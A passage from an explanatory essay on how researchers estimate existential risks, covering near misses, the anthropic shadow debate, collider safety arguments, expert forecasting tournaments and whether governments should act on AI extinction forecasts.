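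A nuclear war also might not cause extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume for illustration that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, though no record exists from which to estimate that figure. Combined with Kennedy's odds, this assumption puts the extinction risk in 1962 at more than four times their most cautious upper limit for natural causes. They conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that this part of their case is far more speculative.

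### What near misses add

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. The calculation above discards this information because it treats 1983 like any other year without a nuclear war. The risk modeller Gordon Woo has argued that analysts should sometimes work out what near misses could have led to, because very rare events will be under-represented in the historical record. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) discusses his proposal in a review of 67 published estimates of existential hazards.

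Counting near misses is not enough to estimate the yearly risk of war. That risk equals the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that a near miss ends in war, which is also unknown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there have been ten serious near misses in 81 years. If each had a 10% chance of ending in war, the yearly risk was about 1.2%. If each had a 1% chance, it was about 0.12%. The chance of all ten ending safely is 0.35 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, so we can distinguish these possibilities from the record only slightly better than we could distinguish yearly risks of 1% and 0.1%.

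The second number may be easier to study, since investigators can look at how many safeguards failed in each incident and what stopped it from escalating. But analysts can read the same incident in opposite ways. One may take Petrov's decision as proof that the world depended on one man's judgement, while another sees a trained officer who was there to catch a faulty machine. A long list of alarms that never led to war is even some evidence that the safeguards are strong. Analysts also disagree about what belongs on the list. Including every alarm that an operator dismissed within a minute lengthens the list but lowers the average chance that an item on it would have led to war.

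The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. According to Beard and colleagues, he openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist. Small disagreements about each step can also multiply into an enormous disagreement about the total risk. Two analyses of the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic used the same simple model, which combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of a biosecurity failure. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

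### Could survival itself mislead us?

So far the argument has treated our survival as ordinary evidence. A well-known objection is that nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, so people who examine the past will always find that their own species survived it. The bias that may result is called an observation selection effect.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives an example. In a given period, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it if it does. Imagine twenty planets like ours. Ten have no eruption, and everyone there survives. The other ten have an eruption, and people survive on only one of them. That leaves eleven inhabited planets, and geologists find traces of an eruption on only one of them. The survivors' records show a frequency of 1 in 11, but the true chance was 1 in 2, 5.5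 times as high.

The gap is larger for deadlier events. If an event always kills everyone, anyone alive to check the record will find no such event in their past, whatever the true risk. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events. They called the unobservable part of the past the anthropic shadow, and thought it could affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares when those estimates rely on traces on Earth. They proposed using evidence that does not depend on our survival. For instance, astronomers can estimate how often a star passes dangerously close by counting nearby stars, and they would get the same answer however lucky the Earth had been.

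Ćirković and colleagues applied the same objection to the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of particle colliders, which the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees made in 1983. One of the feared accidents was vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Because nobody could survive to record such an event, they argued, the Earth's survival through 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays gives no reassurance about colliders.

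Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for a way around the problem. For most catastrophes, they could point to the survival of other objects. No other planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and we would be here to notice if one had. This does not work for vacuum decay, which would reach us at the same moment as any light that could warn us of it, so they used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If vacuum decay were common, it would have destroyed most regions of space early on, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Combining this date with a model of when habitable planets form, they concluded at 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes are, on average, at least 1.1 billion years apart.

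The physicist Adrian Kent objected to the use of the formation date in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). Asteroids can destroy only planets that already exist, so if they strike at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is just as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that forms early. We therefore can't infer the rate from the planet's formation date. The objection holds for most catastrophes but not for vacuum decay, which would destroy existing planets and prevent new ones from forming. Vacuum decay is the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom need the date in the extended version of their paper.

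Kent also disputed the inference from natural collisions to colliders. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that natural collisions would trigger such a disaster at least a thousand times as often as colliders would, so they put the yearly risk from colliders at no more than one in a trillion. Kent replied that the physicists who had supplied the factor of a thousand got a factor of only ten when they made their assumptions cautious enough. Nobody had shown that the probability of the cautious assumptions being right was small compared with one in a trillion.

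Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their bound for the same bias. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or writing, before they could study their past. If the step came by chance, the ceilings rose by no more than a factor of about two, however slow the step usually was. If the extinction rate were very high, the few species that became observers would have done so early, before something killed them, and would look back on a shorter history than ours.

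The bound fails only if becoming an observer takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, because every observer would then find a long past even under a high extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing does not look fixed.

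### The case against the anthropic shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is necessary. The example of the planets describes what survivors will find, but leaves out that their survival is evidence about the risk. High risks make long survival unlikely, so a long history is itself evidence that the risk is low.

For example, suppose that people have a 10% chance of surviving each such eruption, and that they look back over eleven periods and find traces of one. Is the risk per period 1 in 2, as the shadow argument would suggest, or 1 in 11, as the record shows?

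| | If the risk is 1 in 2 | If the risk is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all eleven periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Chance of both | 0.0005 | 0.039 |

Taken alone, what survivors find favours the higher risk by about four to one, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But the fact that they survived favours the lower risk, 1 in 11, by about 280 to one. Together, the two favour the lower risk by about 70 to one. In Thomas's general version of the argument, the two effects cancel, and people with a long enough record should believe that the true risk is close to the frequency they observe.

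Thomas supports this by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She would have existed whether or not humans survived, so nobody would accuse her of survivorship bias for treating their long history as a sign of low risk. A human scientist knows the same facts about the Earth. He knows only one thing more, that he is the human and she is the Martian, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

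The usual examples of survivorship bias differ in how someone picked the sample. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, she learns nothing about the diet from their age, because she chose them for it. If she had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached a hundred, she would have learned a good deal.

If Thomas is right, the bound of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues needs no adjustment, even when observers take a fixed time to appear. Tegmark and Bostrom could also have used our region's survival since the Big Bang, which gives a stricter limit than the Earth's formation date. This objection would also no longer weaken Hut and Rees's cosmic-ray argument.

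The conclusion depends on Thomas's assumption that people should match their credences to known chances in the usual way, even when the outcome also determines how many observers there will ever be. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place among observers reject this assumption, and Thomas expects it to be controversial. Still, a defender of the shadow has to explain why the human and the Martian should disagree.

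For most decisions, the dispute matters less than it seems to. Both sides accept a low upper bound on the risk of natural extinction. The nuclear record is weak because it is short, and neither side can attribute that weakness to the anthropic shadow. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, so if one had happened in 1962, there would almost certainly be people today who knew about it.

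### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Disasters that fall short of extinction have left a much richer record, and researchers often try to extrapolate from it. They plot how often events of each size have happened, fit a curve, and use the curve to estimate the frequency of events larger than any on record. Forecasters do something similar, less formally, when they start from a base rate.

The answer depends heavily on the curve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that disasters killing at least a million people happen once a decade and those killing at least ten million happen once a century. A power law through these two points makes disasters ten times rarer for every tenfold increase in deaths, so it predicts one killing at least 100 million people every thousand years. An exponential curve through the same points makes them ten times rarer for every nine million extra deaths,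 so it predicts one that large every trillion years.

Beard and colleagues mention that researchers have used power laws for deaths from biological attacks and for solar flares, and an exponential curve for deaths in influenza pandemics. More observations of very large events would show which curve is right, but such events are rare. A geophysicist who compared two estimates for extreme solar storms concluded that the probability lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Geologists have a much longer record for volcanoes, but their estimates still differ widely. Published estimates of the interval between eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres include 17,000 years and 1.1 million years.

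Even a curve that fits perfectly can mislead if the largest events happen differently from the smaller ones. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the people there. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone, including people on remote islands, and kill or sterilise almost all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how a natural pandemic could do this by itself. A curve fitted to ordinary pandemics does not account for the difficulty of reaching the last survivors, and a power law will even assign a frequency to pandemics that kill more people than exist.

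For engineered diseases, the historical record could instead understate the danger. An attacker could release several pathogens at once, or choose one that spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill. Natural outbreaks are not planned, so their history is a poor guide to how bad a deliberate one could be.

War presents the same difficulty. In the mid-twentieth century, the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson sorted wars by death toll and found that their frequency fell fairly regularly as the toll rose. The Second World War, the deadliest on record, killed roughly 3% of the world's population. But no war before 1945 could have caused a nuclear winter, and by one estimate a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people that way. More data on past wars would not show whether that estimate is right, because it depends on how much smoke the war would produce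 and how the smoke would affect crops.

### How astronomers narrowed the gap for asteroids

Asteroids once presented a similar problem. Astronomers used craters to work out roughly how often asteroids hit the Earth, and by one estimate one at least a kilometre across hits about every 500,000 years. That makes the chance of such an impact in any given century about 1 in 5,000. Without more information, people could only have assigned that same chance to every century.

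Astronomers then searched for the asteroids themselves. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. The search took slightly longer than planned, but astronomers have now worked out the paths of about 95% of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the remaining chance that an asteroid of that size will hit Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000.

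The estimated risk fell because the survey replaced a frequency for a whole class of asteroids with predictions for nearly every member of the class. If none of the known 95% will hit the Earth this century, the danger comes from the undiscovered 5%. As a rough calculation, one-twentieth of 1 in 5,000 is 1 in 100,000, which is close to the published figure. The survey also avoids the dispute over the anthropic shadow, because a telescope can find an asteroid that is on course to kill everyone as easily as one that will miss.

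The gap is not completely closed. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half. These asteroids would not cause extinction directly, but Baum thinks the threshold for a global catastrophe is so uncertain that analysts should consider any asteroid over 100 metres. The survey also provides little information about comets that arrive from the outer solar system with only months or a few years of warning. Nobody knows how many people would survive an impact like the one 66 million years ago, when an asteroid about ten kilometres across probably killed off the dinosaurs. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one scholar who thinks some human populations would survive.

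The method worked because the dangerous objects already exist, there are few enough large ones to list, and gravity makes their paths predictable for about a century. Geologists can list many of the dangerous volcanoes, but they can't calculate as precisely when one will erupt. A nuclear war depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, and an engineered pathogen may not exist until someone builds it, so a survey would have nothing to find.

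## Can theory or expert judgement take the place of data?

When critics worried that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, physicists could not switch it on to find out. They had to answer with calculations based on what they already knew about particles and stars. One of the best-known cases is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. This case is about as favourable to theory as an existential risk can be, since a collision between two protons is far simpler than a war or an epidemic. Even so, the physicists could not use physics to work out how likely they were to have made a mistake.

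### How a collider might destroy the Earth

A collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together, which concentrates a lot of energy in a very small space. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three ways critics thought this might cause a disaster. One was vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space, which Tegmark and Bostrom tried to rule out.

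Another was strange matter. Ordinary matter consists of electrons and two kinds of quark, and strange matter would also contain a third kind. Some physicists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter and able to convert atomic nuclei into more of itself. If so, a negatively charged strangelet (a small clump of strange matter) produced in a collider could attract nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole planet. Physicists understand strange matter poorly, and their models disagree widely about its stability and charge.

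Critics also feared that the LHC would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted from theory. But some physicists had proposed using colliders to test this prediction, so critics asked how it could guarantee safety while it was still untested.

The main argument for safety was Hut and Rees's earlier one about cosmic rays. These particles from space constantly hit the Moon and the stars, often with much more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, the Moon and the stars should not still be there.

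The Moon's survival is weaker evidence about slow strangelets than about fast ones. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary particle, whatever it creates flies off at great speed and might leave the Moon before reacting with anything. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products can end up moving slowly enough to stay on Earth.

In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues tried to close the gap for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Cosmic rays sometimes collide in open space. Any strangelets they produced would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and eventually end up inside newly forming stars. Dangerous strangelets would destroy those stars, so the rate at which astronomers see stars explode limits how common such strangelets can be. Dar and colleagues put the risk below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran, and their analysis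 became a key part of its safety report.

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had ignored observation selection effects. Ord and colleagues treat this as a demonstrated flaw that the experts had missed. If Thomas is right that survivors don't need to correct for these effects, the original argument never had this flaw. Thomas's paper came nearly twenty years after Tegmark and Bostrom's, so it can take a long time to find out whether even a published argument is sound.

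### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and a reader also has to allow for the possibility that it isn't.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is unsound. Since it can't be both, we can add the two probabilities:

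P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing a vertical bar for "given", we get

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X | A), which is one in a billion. Suppose its argument looks very solid, so that the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand. Suppose also that, if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. Then

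P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be by far the most likely explanation, because the alternative is that a one-in-a-billion event occurred.

The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny. If a report gave a 10% chance of catastrophe and had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the total would lie between 9.99% and 10.09%, whatever the risk would be if the report were flawed. If a report of 10% is mistaken, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher, but there is almost no room below one in a billion, so nearly any other value would be higher. The same reasoning applies to a report that a catastrophe is impossible. Such a report shows only that P(X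 | A) is zero, and there could still be a real risk if the report is wrong.

### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues used retractions, the formal withdrawals of published papers, as one source of evidence on how often careful people make serious mistakes. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large database of biomedical research. In a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the most prominent ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but 62% of those between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, though physicists may make fewer mistakes than biomedical researchers.

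Simple arithmetic also goes wrong surprisingly often. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, but Ord and colleagues doubted that analysts were many orders of magnitude more reliable. They thought one mistake per thousand simple calculations was a reasonable guess. Dar's strangelet analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

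Calculation is only one place where an argument can fail. Ord and colleagues also ask whether the underlying theory is good enough for the purpose, and whether the model built from it leaves out anything important. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculations are correct, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

They assume here that whether someone calculates correctly does not depend on whether the theory or model is any good.

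"Probing the Improbable" (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) gives historical examples of failures in calculation, model and theory. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, in 1954, yielded 15 megatons, although its designers had predicted 4 to 8. They understood the theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed at the level of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from inside.

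Castle Bravo is the most worrying of these for collider safety. The designers were skilled physicists who knew that a mistake could be deadly, and they still left out the most important reaction. But Ord and colleagues picked these famous failures to illustrate a point, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The retraction figures are closer to a rate, but they come mostly from a different science.

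### What happens if the argument is unsound?

P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails, is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have "very little idea" what it is. Suppose again that the report gives one in a billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The result then depends almost entirely on the missing number:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Overall chance of catastrophe |
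|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

A flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. If an engineer makes a mistake in calculating that a bridge will stand, we should trust the bridge about as much as we did before seeing the calculation. P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, should therefore be close to the probability a sensible person would have given if nobody had written the safety report. For strangelets, that depends on how plausible she finds it that they exist, are stable and have the dangerous charge, and the models give different answers on these points. Some flaws would also not change the conclusion. If the strangelet analysis has a 0.3% chance of containing an error, the possibility of error adds more to the total risk than the original two in a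 billion only if the chance of disaster given an error is above about 1 in 1.5 million.

Ord and colleagues therefore ask how low P(X | not A) would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, then with a world population of 6.5 billion at the time, the total risk could be no more than about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They consider this too bold to assume without a substantial argument. Someone who considers strangelets and long-lived black holes very unlikely to exist might think 0.15% is too high, but neither side can settle the disagreement by measurement.

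The same reasoning could seem to rule out almost any action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a mechanism by which it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel. They also apply their formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported risk of one in a billion can be taken at face value, and a 10% chance that the risk is one in a million, the average risk is still about one in ten million.

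The best remedy is to find further arguments that would hold if the first one failed. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did this for black holes in 2008. They first showed that several physical theories predict rapid evaporation. If those theories were wrong and black holes kept an electric charge, the ones that cosmic rays create would stop inside the Earth, which has survived. The collider would therefore add a new danger only if black holes lost their charge without evaporating, which current physics makes unlikely. Even then, dense stars such as white dwarfs would trap black holes that cosmic rays create. Any black hole that could swallow the Earth quickly would also swallow these stars quickly, and astronomers can see white dwarfs that are far too old for this to have happened.

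If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance of both failing is one in a million. Real arguments usually share some assumptions, so the gain is smaller. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that combining arguments still makes the black hole case much stronger than any one of its parts. But they didn't think the safety report should settle the question, and called for a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics to examine it.

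The LHC has now run for years without a disaster, but that is only weak evidence about risks this small. By the 10% standard used to set the upper limit for nuclear war, even 15 uninterrupted years would only show that the yearly risk is below about 14%. The evidence from cosmic rays and white dwarfs is much stronger.

### Better ways to ask an expert

For most existential risks, nobody has a theory as good as those in particle physics. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources in their review, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

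A review of methods for estimating existential risk rated each one on how well it uses the available evidence and deals with uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it, and how useful its results are for policy. No method did well on all four. One person's unexplained opinion is very easy to obtain, but it gives little idea of how uncertain that person is. Bayesian networks handle uncertainty much better. Analysts draw a diagram of the conditions that could lead to a disaster, estimate how strongly each depends on the others, and can update the whole diagram when they learn something new. These networks take a lot of skill to build, and the review found none that had been used to study an existential risk directly.

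Beard and colleagues especially wanted researchers to make more use of structured questioning. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give their answers and reasons over several rounds. After each round, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, people with extreme answers have to defend them, and everyone can revise. The anonymity helps stop a famous expert from swaying the group, although experts may still move towards a consensus just to avoid standing out.

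Careful questioning can also draw out judgements that experts would not otherwise have made. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic biological risks, asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that would kill a billion people. Many denied that this could ever happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then asked them to describe what such a disease would need to be like. They ended up in reasonable agreement, and only one still called it impossible, because he or she believed public health services would always respond well enough. None would let him quote them, because they thought that discussing such an extreme event could damage their reputations.

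Manheim's method drew out what the experts knew but couldn't add to it. The usual way to decide whose judgement deserves more weight is to test people on questions with known answers, but Beard and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for extinction. An expert who is good at predicting next year's AI systems may or may not be good at predicting extinction.

Seth Baum replied to the review that researchers face a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, since more rigorous methods tend to take more time and expertise. Beard and colleagues agreed, but thought the field could easily improve on both. For instance, people who offer an opinion could, with little effort, write down their reasoning and say how uncertain they are. According to the review, experts fail to do this because of concerns about reputation. Admitting uncertainty may make them seem less credible, and showing their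 reasoning lets others look for mistakes in it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get careful judgements about extinction from 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two.

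Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. They had to write down their reasons, and the organisers paid prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers could not reward a correct forecast of human extinction after the event, so for long-term questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that if everyone is trying to find the most reasonable answer, working it out yourself is the best way to predict what the others will say.

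The organisers knew the limits of this approach. A few months earlier, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that forecasting tournaments fit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term questions that stand in for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

The two groups gave very different answers. The table shows their median forecasts for the years up to 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within about five years.

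| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds during months of paid argument between the groups, even among the most active participants. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. This suggests that their answers reflected a general view of how dangerous the world is, as well as the evidence about each threat.

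In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and any embarrassing result was far off. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were.

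The format may also have contributed. Participants discussed dozens of questions in written comments, often waiting a long time for a reply, and some felt they never reached the points they disagreed on. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find the short-term questions whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

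The 6% figure is also not a reliable guide to what experts in general believe, because the experts who stayed to the end may have been unusually willing to take the subject seriously. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

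Even the wording of a question can greatly change the answer. The institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

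The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Someone answering in percentages thinks of numbers between 1 and 100, while someone who has just read about lightning thinks of very long odds. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and probably less easily swayed. But a 750,000-fold effect could be much smaller among them and still exceed the gap between the two groups' estimates.

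Breaking the question into steps does not necessarily help. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had assumed that Trump must survive six stages, with a 50% chance at each. titotal suggests that Silver went wrong by treating the stages as too independent, since a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than he looked and more likely to survive the rest. Estimates of extinction that multiply a long chain of probabilities can be too low for the same reason.

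### Does a good short-term record help?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. Across three written benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The Olympiad result surprised them most. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

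The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. So they did not underestimate technological progress in general.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the existing trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat continuing the trend.

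The record so far gives no good reason to prefer either group's extinction forecasts. The experts were less wrong about AI progress and more worried about AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

This result should make anyone who thought AI was safe because it would progress slowly more worried. The superforecasters' answers suggest roughly how much more. When the organisers asked them to suppose that AI matching human abilities, or transforming the economy, would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI. But four times their original 0.38% is about 1.5%, still only half the experts' 3%. Much of the disagreement is about what would happen after such systems exist, and benchmark scores from 2025 can't resolve that.

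More forecasts can be scored in 2030, which will test whether people can predict events several years ahead. But the test will still cover only events that people survive. Someone who is excellent at predicting the price of hydrogen and the speed of AI progress may have no special insight into whether people could keep control of a much more capable system.

### Should governments act on these numbers?

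In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on forecasts of existential risk when making AI policy. A government has to be able to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone's guess about extinction is sufficient justification. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, or to researchers and companies making forecasts.

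Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. An insurer can justify its estimate for a new driver by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers, who form a reference class. The reference classes people have suggested for extinction caused by AI include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these indicates whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. An astronomer can rely on a tested theory of how asteroids move, but no such theory exists for technological progress and government. Without a reference class or a theory, they argue, the forecaster is only putting a number on a hunch. They note that a quarter of the AI experts in a forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

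Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is a poor guide to whether she exaggerates very small risks, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize such exaggeration. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a number below 1%. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Underestimates can be penalized much more heavily. Under the first rule, a forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has good reason to choose the higher end of her range.

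The figure of a hundred million depends on the setup, in which only one in a hundred events is rare enough to reveal the difference. A test made up entirely of rare events would need far fewer. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 460 unrelated events and none of them happened, we would have good evidence that her estimates were too high, because if they were right, that result would have only about a 1% chance of occurring. Telling a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten-thousand risk would take vastly more events. Even someone with a perfect record of forecasting rare floods and bank failures might not be good at forecasting extinction, so the lack of a reference class remains the more serious problem.

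An employee of the forecasting website Metaculus replied that people who refuse to use numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. In a survey, 23 NATO officers gave widely varying probabilities for phrases such as "highly unlikely". A policymaker who hears that a risk is "negligible" can't tell whether the speaker means one in a thousand or one in a billion. Numbers also make it easier to see what would change someone's mind. If two people say in advance how much their estimates of extinction risk would rise after an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a power grid, an observer can learn where they disagree even if neither estimate is reliable.

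She also pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Commentators were still contradicting each other that month, while the combined Metaculus forecast of an invasion had risen from 34% in mid-December to 70% by 11 February. The example shows that a group can produce useful numbers for an event many people thought unprecedented. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this because they agree that forecasting works for geopolitics. States have invaded their neighbours before, and everyone found out within three months whether the forecast was right.

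The reply is most convincing when people use the numbers to explain their reasoning, and less convincing when officials multiply them by eight billion lives and act on the result. Informed people in the tournament disagreed so widely about AI that the result of such a calculation depends mostly on whose forecast is used.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader added that governments should also ask whether their policies would be good enough if the risk were high.

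The objection is a good one. Showing that a forecaster had no basis for saying 10% removes a reason to believe the risk is high, without giving a reason to believe it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk because, they say, people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates first. This principle is about who has to make the case for a policy, and it would apply equally whether the true risk was 10% or one in a million.

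## If the risks we can study turn out small, what follows for the rest?

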